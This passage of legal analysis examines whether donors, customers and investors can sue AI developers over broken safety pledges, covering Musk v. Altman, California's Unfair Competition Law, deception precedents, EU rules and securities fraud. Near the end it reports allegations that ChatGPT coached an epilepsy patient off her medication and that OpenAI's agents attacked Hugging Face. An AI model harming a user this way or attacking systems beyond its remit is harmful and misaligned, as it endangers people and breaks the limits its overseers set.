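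Musk's false-advertising claim comes closest to the situation of someone who reads a safety pledge on a company's website. He cited OpenAI's December 2015 statement, which promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". But he had already agreed to fund the project that June, and his own exhibits showed that he had helped write the statement. Gonzalez Rogers therefore concluded that he had not relied on OpenAI's public statements to his detriment, and dismissed the claim. An ordinary customer wouldn't have this problem, because she wouldn't have helped write the pledge.

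Musk's fraud claim was stronger. The judge ruled in 2025 that the assurances Musk described were more than puffery (boasts too vague to rely on). California law also treats a promise as a false statement of fact if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it, and by January 2026 Musk had Brockman's notes as evidence of what Brockman intended. But Musk dropped the fraud claims before the jury considered them. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* dates this to 25 April 2026, two days before the trial began, but the site gives the wrong year for his state suit, so this date may also be wrong.

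### Whether a donor may sue

Until 1964, only the state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the California Supreme Court ruled in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* that others with a "sufficient special interest", such as a charity's trustees, could also sue, though it still wanted to protect charities from harassing suits by the general public. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor that had endowed a professorship at UCLA sue over the university's alleged failure to meet the conditions of the gift.

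OpenAI argued that Musk had no such right. The second Restatement of Trusts, a summary of trust law that the California Supreme Court relied on in *Holt*, expressly said that the settlor, the person who creates a charitable trust, could not sue to enforce it. The third edition, published in 2012, expressly allows such suits, but OpenAI's lawyers argued that California had never adopted this change. Gonzalez Rogers answered that California courts treat the third edition as an update of the second and don't adopt it phrase by phrase. She also found that Musk had a special interest, partly because he had kept a right to advise on how the money was used.

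Her reading is reasonable, but another judge could disagree with it, because she was a federal judge applying state law and cited no California Supreme Court decision adopting the new rule on settlors.

Musk had also donated through intermediaries. He gave some of the money through YC.org, a charity that accepted donations for OpenAI until OpenAI obtained its own tax-exempt status. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund legally owns the gifts it receives and passes the money to charities that the donor recommends, but it has no legal duty to follow the recommendations. OpenAI said that Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the money before it reached OpenAI.

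For this argument OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that a donor could not sue over the fees his fund charged. Gonzalez Rogers thought there was an important difference, because Pinkert had never had a say over the money spent on fees. Musk had a right to recommend where his money went, had used it to recommend OpenAI, and was suing the charity that ended up with the money. Nobody had found a case of YC.org or a fund failing to pass it on. She added that a ruling for OpenAI would leave donors unable to enforce a large share of charitable trusts.

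### The evidence for a trust

To prove a charitable trust, Musk had to show that he intended to create one, that there was property for it, and that its purpose was charitable. OpenAI's lawyers concentrated on the purpose, arguing that he had made an ordinary gift for OpenAI's general use, which does not create a trust. Musk testified that he had donated on two terms, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source.

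Under the Restatement, a gift to a hospital for whatever the hospital needs creates no trust, but a gift "to support medical research" does, even if the hospital was going to do research anyway. Gonzalez Rogers reasoned from this example that a donor could give money to OpenAI on condition that it stayed as it was. She found a genuine dispute about whether Musk had done so and left it for trial. The main evidence she cited for the two terms was his own testimony.

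At the trial, Musk's lawyers offered earlier messages. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that when Altman asked Musk for $30 million in 2015, Musk replied that they should discuss governance first because he didn't want to fund something that went "in what turns out to be the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. A jury could have read this exchange as Musk setting a condition and Altman accepting it, or as two founders still working out what they wanted. The 2017 assurances were more explicit, but OpenAI pointed out that they came after Musk had given most of the money.

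Musk accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach the trust. In a March 2018 email, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Gonzalez Rogers treated the email as evidence that Microsoft may have known of a breach, and left that question for trial too.

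### The trial and the verdict

The trial lasted three weeks. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case, explains that the nine jurors only advised the judge because the remaining claims were mainly equitable, a type that judges traditionally decide without a jury. According to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026), the verdict form put the questions about timing first. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jurors unanimously found that both claims against OpenAI had been filed too late. As the form instructed, they then stopped without answering the remaining questions.

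Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and adopted it in a written order on 20 May. The jurors never answered the questions about whether OpenAI had breached the trust, so Law360 was misleading when it opened its report by saying they had "cleared" the company of a breach.

The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the limitation periods as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk filed on 5 August 2024, so the trust claim was late if he knew of the breach, or should have known, before 5 August 2021. The cutoff for the unjust enrichment claim was 5 August 2022.

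The verdict also meant that the judge did not have to decide what damages a breach would have warranted. The Decoder (2026) puts Musk's claim at $134 billion, and the Free Press Journal puts it at $150 billion. Both figures are more than three thousand times what he gave OpenAI. Shortly before the trial, he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the 2025 restructuring.

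### When did the clock start?

Under California's discovery rule, a limitation period does not begin until the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. OpenAI could point to several warnings before August 2021. Musk testified that in 2017 he began to suspect he was "being swindled", and he stopped his quarterly payments. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk answered neither message, but that March he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 model, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

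Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and disclosed too little at each step. Altman told him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit", yet OpenAI had set the cap on their returns at more than $250 billion. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or that OpenAI had moved substantially all its assets out of the nonprofit. Musk said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. The judge thought a jury should resolve these "competing narratives".

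A donor in this position can easily go from being too early to sue to being too late. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit was still in charge, that investors' returns were capped and that the mission still came first. A judge might well have found no breach yet. By 2024 the change was much harder to deny, but OpenAI could argue that he had watched it happen for years. Under the discovery rule, a suspicious donor is worse off than a trusting one, and a donor who complains in public creates evidence against himself. One way to avoid this problem is to ask the charity, at the first worrying step, to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the limitations period while the two sides talk. If the charity refuses, the donor at least knows to see a lawyer soon.

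The jurors did not say which event started the limitation period, so the verdict offers little guidance on how much gradual change is enough to start it. The start may also depend on the kind of promise. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), the California Supreme Court let a customer sue over recent overcharges on a copier lease, even though he had known about the first ones for too long to sue over them, because each new overcharge could start its own limitation period. Similarly, if a developer promised to test every new model before release, each untested release would arguably be a new breach. A promise to remain a nonprofit is harder to divide into separate breaches, though a donor could try arguing that each transfer of assets was one.

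### The two sides' accounts, and the appeal

OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk had donated without conditions and that OpenAI had spent the money years before the cut-off dates. They said OpenAI had restructured because it needed money to compete with Google DeepMind, and that the nonprofit now held a stake worth roughly $200 billion, making it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", since Musk had founded a rival company, xAI, in 2023.

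Musk maintains that Altman and Brockman enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", and his lawyers pointed to Brockman's $30 billion stake. He called the verdict "a calendar technicality". In a post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), he accused the judge of granting a "free license to loot charities if you can keep the looting quiet". He is right that nobody ruled on whether OpenAI did anything wrong, but the claim about a free license is overstated. The discovery rule protects donors whom a charity has kept uninformed, and the jury did not accept that Musk was one of them. California also gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case.

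Musk announced an appeal at once, but he could not simply file one, because the case has a second phase covering antitrust and other competition claims by Musk and xAI, and counterclaims by OpenAI. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate final judgment on the first phase so that he could appeal without waiting for the rest. She had not done so by mid-August 2026, according to Mondaq, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute, and a settlement could prevent any appeal from being heard.

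Musk will have trouble overturning the verdict on appeal, because when he knew enough to sue is a question of fact. The judge suggested this herself, Fortune (2026) reported. He would have a better chance if he argued that she made a legal error, for example in how she explained the discovery rule to the jurors.

### Promises to a donor and promises to the public

A future donor to an AI charity can cite the January 2026 order as persuasive authority to support her right to sue, even if she gave through a fund. The order also suggests that a condition can be as simple as asking the charity to stay as it is. She would be wise to put the condition in a signed gift agreement. Musk gave $38 million without one and spent much of the case arguing about what old emails meant.

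Someone who reads a developer's safety framework is in a much weaker position. She has given the company no property to hold for a purpose, and any subscription fee she pays is for a service. Even a small donor to OpenAI's nonprofit would probably lose if she gave for its general purposes. The theory also works only against a charity or someone holding charitable assets, and most frontier developers are commercial companies.

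The case also did not test a promise about safety. Musk sued over OpenAI's structure and openness, and Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence about AI safety. She would not let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about it either. Law360 reported her saying that there might one day be a federal trial over AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". The founders' agreement that safety should be "a first-class requirement" might count as a charitable purpose, since the Restatement allows very broad ones. But a donor would still have to show when OpenAI stopped treating safety that way, which is much harder than showing that it set up a for-profit company.

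State attorneys general can sue without having donated anything. Peter Molk, a law professor at the University of Florida, told Metz and Rocha that public anger over the case could give the attorneys general a reason to re-examine the structure they had approved (*OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead*).

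## Can customers sue over a broken safety pledge as false advertising?

A customer can sue over a broken safety pledge as false advertising. This is probably her best route, because she doesn't need to prove that the pledge was a contract. When the White House announced AI companies' voluntary commitments in 2023, Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* noted that the commitments had no enforcement terms, but that a company that broke them might face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for deceiving the public. Customers cannot sue under the FTC's statute, but every US state has its own law against misleading buyers, and nearly all of these laws let buyers sue.

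The customer argues that the pledge was false, that it influenced her decision to pay, and that she lost money as a result. But the pledge may be too vague to be false, or may have been true when the company published it, and few subscribers will have read it.

### The three prongs of California's statute

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all headquartered in California, so plaintiffs often sue them under that state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The UCL prohibits misleading advertising and any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A plaintiff needs to prove only one of those three grounds, which lawyers call prongs.

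Under the UCL, a practice is unlawful if it violates some other law. A plaintiff can usually base a UCL claim on that violation even if the other law has no private right of action. In a 2025 suit that McGuireWoods (2025) described as unconventional, for example, the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of practising psychotherapy without a licence through ChatGPT. Breaking a voluntary commitment isn't unlawful in itself, since no statute required the company to make it. But a California statute prohibits website operators from violating their own posted privacy policies, so a customer can base a UCL claim on such a violation. Whether the newer AI statutes do the same for safety frameworks is a separate question.

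Courts have never settled on a test for unfairness in consumer cases. Some judges weigh the harm to customers against the usefulness of the practice. Others ask whether the practice offends a policy the legislature has adopted, and still others ask whether it causes a substantial injury that customers could not reasonably have avoided. A customer might argue under any of these tests that a developer treated her unfairly by advertising expensive safety evaluations and then skipping them, but she could not predict which test her judge would use.

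The fraudulent prong fits a broken pledge best. The plaintiff has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive members of the public, which judges decide by asking what a reasonable consumer would have understood. Despite the prong's name, she doesn't have to prove that the company lied on purpose. Even a literally true statement can be deceptive if it leaves a false impression.

### What the customer must have lost

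Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) on behalf of the public, even someone who had never dealt with the company. Voters ended this with Proposition 64. A private plaintiff must now have "lost money or property" because of the challenged practice, so someone who uses a chatbot for free will usually fail this requirement.

The leading case on lost money is *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court*. James Benson sued the lock manufacturer Kwikset for labelling its locksets "Made in U.S.A." although some contained foreign parts, and he won at trial. Voters passed Proposition 64 while the case was on appeal, so Benson amended his complaint to say that he would not have bought the locks without the label (Werdegar, 2011). An appeals court held that he had lost nothing. According to Gibson Dunn (2011), the court reasoned that the buyers' "patriotic desire" to buy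 American had gone unfulfilled, but that their locks worked and they did not claim to have paid extra for the label.

The California Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2011. It held that a buyer has lost money if a false label persuaded her to buy something she would not otherwise have bought. The court reasoned that people pay for how and where a product is made, as with kosher food and conflict-free diamonds, so a buyer misled about such a quality has lost money even if a judge sees no practical difference between the product she got and the one advertised. Appellate Strategist's *California Supreme Court Establishes Economic Injury Threshold* (2011) complained that the ruling turned a customer's feeling of having been duped into an economic injury.

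This reasoning helps a chatbot subscriber a good deal. A model writes the same emails whether or not its developer tested whether it could help someone make a pathogen, so the developer could argue that she got the service she paid for. In *Hansen v. Newegg*, an online retailer accused of advertising fake discounts argued that the customer had received the "products he wanted for the prices he agreed to pay". The California Court of Appeal still let him sue. A subscriber who saw a false claim about testing and would have chosen a rival's model without it is in much the same position. If she would have paid the same price anyway, she has lost nothing under *Kwikset*.

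### Putting a figure on the overpayment

Proving that she lost something is easier than proving how much. Suppose that a developer charges $30 a month for a subscription and states on its sales page that outside experts test every model before release. It has 500,000 subscribers in California, who stay for eight months on average, and it never ran the tests. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The overpayment is

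N × m × (p − v),

where N is the number of subscribers, m the number of months, p the price they paid and v the price the subscription would have fetched if buyers had known the truth.

The subscribers' economist estimates v with a survey. She shows buyers pairs of imaginary subscriptions that differ in price, speed and testing, asks which one in each pair they would buy, and works out from their choices how much the testing is worth to them. She concludes that an untested model would have sold for $27. The developer's economist replies that a rival with no testing pledge also charges $30, so v is $30.

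| How the court measures the loss | Loss per month | Per subscriber | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund | $30 | $240 | $120 million |
| Survey estimate, all subscribers | $3 | $24 | $12 million |
| Survey estimate, only the 10% who saw the claim | $3 | $24 | $1.2 million |
| Developer's estimate | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A full refund is unlikely, because the subscribers had a working chatbot for eight months. The choice between the second and third rows depends on the theory of the case. If the claim about testing raised the market price, everyone overpaid, including people who never saw it. If it only attracted extra customers at an unchanged price, only those customers have a complaint. The developer will also object that the survey shows what buyers would pay, while a market price depends on what sellers would accept too. That objection is fair, and a careful economist would check her estimate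 against what happened to real prices when developers introduced or dropped such claims.

Customers can prove that a company misled them and still get neither a refund nor an injunction. Smokers in California persuaded a trial judge that Philip Morris had misled buyers into thinking its "light" cigarettes were less harmful. The judge refused to order refunds because the smokers hadn't proved how much less the cigarettes were worth than the price they paid, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. They also got no injunction, because the company had already stopped using the word "light".

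### Limited remedies

A private plaintiff can win only restitution (the return of money the company took from her) and an injunction under the UCL. The California Supreme Court confirmed in 2003 that she cannot recover damages. So the UCL will not compensate a company whose systems an AI agent broke into, or a family whose son died after talking to a chatbot, beyond any fees they paid. Arnold & Porter (2011) likewise predicted from *Kwikset* that plaintiffs would find it easier to bring these claims than to recover money on them.

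California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act does allow damages, including punitive damages, for certain kinds of deception. But it protects only people who buy for personal, family or household purposes, and some judges have doubted that it covers software. Plaintiffs usually plead both statutes.

A plaintiff can seek an injunction even if she cannot get restitution. The California Supreme Court said so in *Kwikset*, in a passage that The UCL Practitioner's *Kwikset expressly disapproves Buckland and Citizens of Humanity on restitution issue* (2011) describes as especially important. But the injunction may not make AI any safer. Because the wrong is the false statement, the natural remedy is an order to stop making it. A developer that had skipped its promised tests could comply by deleting the promise from its website, without ever running the tests.

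### Is a safety framework advertising at all?

A developer will often argue that it published its safety framework to inform governments and researchers, and that the First Amendment protects the framework as a contribution to public debate. Companies have little constitutional protection for false commercial speech, which roughly means speech that promotes a sale, but much more for speech about public affairs.

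The closest precedent is *Kasky v. Nike*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2002 by four votes to three. After reports of abuse in the Asian factories that made its shoes, Nike said in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials that the workers were protected from abuse and earned what local law required. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the UCL, alleging that these statements were false. Nike replied that it had been taking part in a debate about globalisation.

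The majority looked at who was speaking, to whom, and about what. Nike sold shoes, was addressing people who might buy them or influence buyers, and was making factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales. The majority therefore treated the statements as commercial speech, even though they did not look like advertisements and concerned a subject of public controversy. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, mostly to pay for factory monitoring, so no court decided whether it had told the truth. Kasky had not claimed to have lost any money, so he could no longer bring the same case after Proposition 64.

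On this reasoning, some parts of a safety framework are commercial speech and others are not. "We test each model for its ability to help with biological weapons" is a factual claim about how the company makes its product, while "Governments should require such tests" is a political opinion. The developer's argument that its framework is not commercial speech is strongest for a technical document sent only to regulators, and much weaker if its sales staff send the framework to hospitals and banks that are choosing a model.

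Federal judges don't have to follow California's view of the First Amendment, and some have defined advertising more narrowly. Prager University, a nonprofit that makes conservative videos, accused YouTube of falsely presenting itself as open to all viewpoints. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim, partly because YouTube had published its moderation rules to explain how the service worked, not to promote it. A developer could make the same argument about its safety framework. But Prager sued under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that businesses use against each other. That statute covers only "commercial advertising or promotion" and is narrower than the UCL.

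### Boasts and goals

Even in an advertisement, a company isn't liable for mere boasts, known as puffery. The Ninth Circuit distinguishes puffery from fact mostly by how specific a claim is. In a 1997 case about grass seed, it thought the slogan "Less is More" was puffery on its own, but that testing could disprove "50% Less Mowing." In the Prager case, it called YouTube's statement that everyone "deserves to have a voice" puffery.

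Under this approach, "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" would almost certainly be puffery, while "Outside experts test every model before release" would not. Much of what developers publish is harder to classify because it describes a fairly specific goal that the company may never reach. Environmental pledges raise the same difficulty, and a recent case about one of them is the best guide to how judges might treat AI developers' pledges.

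Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued Coca-Cola in Washington, D.C. over what the company said about plastic waste. Coca-Cola had set goals, such as making all its packaging recyclable by 2025 and, by 2030, helping to collect a bottle or can for every one it sold. It had also made vaguer statements about a "World Without Waste". Earth Island alleged that the company was producing 2.9 million metric tons of plastic waste a year and had no plans that could achieve the goals.

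The trial judge dismissed the case. He thought the statements were aspirations that nobody could prove true or false, that they concerned the company's character and not its drinks, and that Earth Island had taken them from different places and combined them. He also doubted that judges were suited to the task, writing that courts "cannot be expected to determine whether a company is actually committed" to such ideals, as quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Coca-Cola Must Once Again Face Sustainable Lawsuit*.

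The D.C. Court of Appeals revived the case in August 2024. As Judge Deahl (2024) explained in *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company*, someone who announces a goal also implies that he now intends to take steps that could achieve it. If he has no such intention, he has misled his listeners about a fact, his own state of mind. The court was willing to consider the statements together, at least those on the same website, because a curious customer could come across them together. It also held that the making and disposal of a bottle are part of the product, and rejected Coca-Cola's First Amendment defence for much the same reasons as in *Kasky*.

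An AI developer would have trouble distinguishing this case. If recycling a bottle after use counts as part of the drink, then testing a model before release surely counts as part of the chatbot. A promise to protect model weights from thieves is harder to tie to the product, because it mainly benefits strangers, not the subscriber. But after *Kwikset*, the subscriber could still say she preferred to buy from a company that protected its weights.

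The ruling has limits. The judges assumed that Earth Island's allegations were true, and Deahl acknowledged that reasonable consumers might dismiss talk of sustainability as "vacuous corporate jargon", a question he left for trial. The court also applied an unusually broad statute, which covers "innuendo and ambiguity" and doesn't require anyone to have been misled. It also lets a public-interest group sue on behalf of consumers without having bought anything.

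Other judges have taken a stricter view. In *Bimbo Bakeries v. Sycamore* (2022), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, overturned a jury's verdict against a bakery that sold bread in Utah as "local" but baked it in other states. The court reasoned that "local" has no fixed meaning, so nobody could prove the claim false and evidence of how shoppers understood the word was irrelevant. Deahl rejected this approach. A word with a vague boundary can still plainly not apply to something far outside it, as when a football fan in Washington calls a Los Angeles team "local".

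He has the stronger argument. "Rigorous testing" is vague too, but a developer that ran no tests at all would mislead people by using the phrase. *Bimbo Bakeries* was a Lanham Act case, though, and neither ruling binds a judge in California. Courts there usually let a jury decide what a reasonable consumer would think, but they do dismiss claims about mere slogans. A plaintiff there would have a better chance suing over one specific sentence than over a developer's general image as a responsible company.

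### Was the promise false when the company made it?

Even on the D.C. court's generous reading, a deception claim requires more than a failure to reach a goal. Suppose a developer promises in January to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety research. The statement was true if the developer intended to do so and changed its mind in June, but false if executives had already approved a budget for the year that gave safety research 2%. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* reports that Florida's attorney general has made an allegation of this kind, claiming that OpenAI devoted 1 to 2% of its computing power to safety instead of a promised 20%. Those percentages alone don't show what OpenAI intended when it made the promise.

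Evidence of a company's intentions is usually in budgets and internal messages, which a plaintiff can demand only after her case survives a motion to dismiss. In federal court, her complaint must also describe any alleged fraud in detail, including who said what and when. She may therefore need a former employee's account or a leaked memo to sue at all.

A customer can avoid much of this difficulty if the company leaves an old promise on display. Suppose the developer wrote "outside experts test every model before release" in January, when it was true, and stopped the tests in June. A customer who reads the sentence in September and subscribes has read a false statement about the present, whatever the company intended in January. The judges in the Coca-Cola case stressed that Earth Island was suing only over statements the company was still making. A developer that promptly updates its framework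 when its practice changes is much safer from this kind of claim than one that forgets to. For the same reason, it is hard to use false-advertising law against an open change of policy, such as Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause. A customer who subscribed before the change would need evidence that Anthropic did not mean the pledge while she was relying on it.

### Did buyers see it?

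A customer who never read the pledge has the same problem as the airline passengers who had not read Northwest's privacy policy. Under the fraudulent prong, she must allege that she relied on the false statement. The statement need not have been her only reason for buying. If the company ran a long advertising campaign, she doesn't have to identify the exact advertisement she saw.

Because each subscriber has lost so little, these cases are worth bringing only as class actions, in which one or two named plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. In 2009, at an earlier stage of the smokers' case, the California Supreme Court ruled that only the named plaintiffs must show that they relied on the statement and lost money. Mayer Brown (2011) predicted that *Kwikset* would make lower courts disagree even more about which classes to allow.

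Federal courts have since been strict about claims that few people saw. Honda advertised a braking system meant to reduce the harm from collisions, and car owners sued, saying Honda had not disclosed the system's limits. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit set aside an order that had let them sue as a nationwide class, partly because Honda's campaign was so small that many of the owners had probably never seen the advertisements.

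Far fewer people have read most safety frameworks than have read a car advertisement, so a class of everyone who subscribed to a chatbot would probably fail on this ground if the only false statement was on page 14 of a PDF. The plaintiffs' chances are better if the company repeated the claim on its pricing page or in the app. Business customers may also have a stronger case than consumers, since a bank's purchasing department, for example, may have asked for the framework and kept a record of reading it.

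### The European rule on codes of conduct

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 directly addresses broken voluntary commitments. Under Article 6(2)(b), a company misleads consumers if it fails to keep a commitment in a code of conduct it has agreed to be bound by. The commitment must be "firm" and "capable of being verified" rather than aspirational, and the company must have indicated in its marketing that the code binds it. The breach must also be likely to lead an average consumer to make a buying decision she would not otherwise have made.

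The directive defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by law, for traders who undertake to follow it. The Seoul commitments of 2024 fit this definition fairly well, though a company could argue that it never undertook to be bound by a document labeled voluntary. A developer's own safety framework fits less well, because one company wrote it for itself. A consumer could still challenge false statements in it under the directive's general ban on misleading practices.

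The requirement that a commitment be firm and verifiable would exclude many AI pledges. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 easily meets it. The promise not to deploy a model above an intolerable level of risk is firm enough, but hard for an outsider to verify while each company judges its own risk. A pledge that a company "will aim to" do something would presumably count as aspirational. The marketing condition may exclude even more. The British government's publication of the Seoul text would not be enough for a subscriber in Lyon to rely on it. The subscriber would need something like a sales page telling customers that the developer follows the commitments.

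If she succeeds, she may get more than she would under the UCL. Since 2022, EU countries have had to give access to compensation to consumers harmed by an unfair practice and, where relevant, a price reduction or a way out of the contract. The EU also has stricter rules for environmental goals like Coca-Cola's, but nothing similar for claims about AI safety. Since 27 September 2026, a company has not been allowed to advertise its future environmental performance without a detailed public plan, with measurable targets, that an independent expert regularly checks.

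### The suits of 2025 and 2026

No American court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer's safety pledge misled its customers. The nearest ruling came in a suit over how much usage subscribers got for their money. Anthropic advertised its Claude Max plans, which cost $100 and $200 a month, as offering "5x or 20x more usage" than its cheaper Pro plan. Two subscribers said this was true only of each five-hour session, because weekly caps kept their total use well below those multiples. One of them, Karl Kahn, said in the complaint that a single session used up about 15% of his weekly allowance, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Sued for Fraud*. Anthropic called the suit a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception", as Berg (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

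In November 2026 Alex Tse, a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco, let the subscribers pursue their main claims, which were deceptive advertising, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that he found it plausible that consumers would read the multiples as applying to a whole month. Anthropic had explained the limits elsewhere on its website, but Tse thought the explanations were too far from the main sales pages to justify ending the case at this stage. He dismissed the UCL claim but allowed the subscribers to amend it. News reports did not give his reason, but federal judges in California often dismiss UCL claims when the plaintiff could get damages under another law.

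The ruling shows that a plaintiff can base a claim on a number on a sales page about something the customer is buying. It may also help a safety plaintiff, because a developer that advertises "independent safety testing" on its pricing page may not be able to rely on qualifications placed in a long technical document elsewhere. But Tse decided only that the advertising could plausibly have misled people, and Anthropic may still win.

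The suits over deaths and mental illness also plead the UCL, but mostly not because of a broken pledge. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes a group of cases against OpenAI that a San Francisco judge has coordinated. Several of the complaints link the harm to a lack of meaningful safety testing before OpenAI launched GPT-4o (Batt and Dinçer, *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, 2025). This is mainly an argument that the product was defective, and a plaintiff can make it without showing that anyone read a promise about testing. The coordination order settles only how the cases will run. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a related suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, but he was deciding whether it overlapped too much with the state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot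 role won't be halted*, 2026).

One newer complaint does quote a published safety document. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT coached her off her medication over about 25 days before she died. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that they cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. Users cannot override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on medical advice has lower authority. The parents use this difference to argue that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit and chose not to set one on medication advice. They don't say that OpenAI broke the rulebook. OpenAI had not answered in court when the report appeared.

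Two ChatGPT users have brought a case that is closer to a broken-promise claim, but it concerns privacy. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, because workers at outside companies review millions of chats (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). So far, state officials have relied most directly on developers' statements about safety. For example, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public, before its agents attacked Hugging Face, that it tested experimental models under strict control.

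## Can investors sue over safety statements?

Investors can sue over a false safety statement if it distorted the price at which they bought or sold shares. The sums are much larger than in a customer's case. The chatbot subscriber in the earlier example overpaid by $24, while a pension fund with a million shares in a developer loses $10 million if the price drops by $10. But securities law compensates only for a financial loss that the falsehood caused, and a broken safety pledge may not cause one.

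### Which developers have public shareholders?

Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have traded on US exchanges for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November, when it sold about 980 million shares at $83 each (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). OpenAI is still privately held. Outsiders may find it hard to tell when a company is preparing to list, because it can file the first draft of its prospectus confidentially, as Anthropic (2026) did on 1 June, almost five months before it published one.

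No investor appears to have sued a frontier developer yet over failing to follow its safety framework. The closest cases are about exaggerated claims for AI products. In June 2025, for example, Apple shareholders sued the company, alleging that it had misled them about how soon an improved version of Siri would be ready.

### Fraud under Rule 10b-5

Most shareholder fraud suits rely on Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The plaintiff must have bought or sold shares. She must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement, that the statement was material (important to a reasonable investor), that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it, that she relied on it, and that she lost money as a result.

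Suppose a developer tells investors in March, "We follow our safety framework." The framework requires outside experts to test every new model, but in February the developer released one without those tests. The statement is about the present, so an investor who sues over it has to compare the company's conduct with the framework in force at the time. An investor suing Anthropic would first have to find the right version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls "our voluntary framework", lists nine versions since 2023, five of them from 2026.

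A company that had never mentioned safety tests would probably not be liable to investors, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths but not pure silence.

The developer will argue that a voluntary policy is not material because investors care about revenue instead. Anthropic would have some trouble making this argument because it told investors that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It also warned them that safety incidents could hurt its business.

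Intent is harder to prove. Since 1995, Congress has required investors to set out facts that strongly suggest intent before they can demand the company's documents. The inference of fraud must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. If the framework is ambiguous, an executive can plausibly say he thought the company was complying. An internal warning would make that less believable. Anthropic has an anonymous channel through which staff can report potential violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a report had reached an executive before he told investors that the company was following the policy, it would be very strong evidence against him.

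Investors in a public company can prove reliance much more easily than consumers can. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed judges to presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements. An investor who buys at that price is therefore presumed to have relied on those statements, even if she never read them. A false claim deep in a PDF may support a shareholder class action even if it wouldn't help subscribers sue. OpenAI's private investors can also use Rule 10b-5, but without a public market for their shares, they would have to show that they actually relied on the statement.

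### Generic assurances and specific ones

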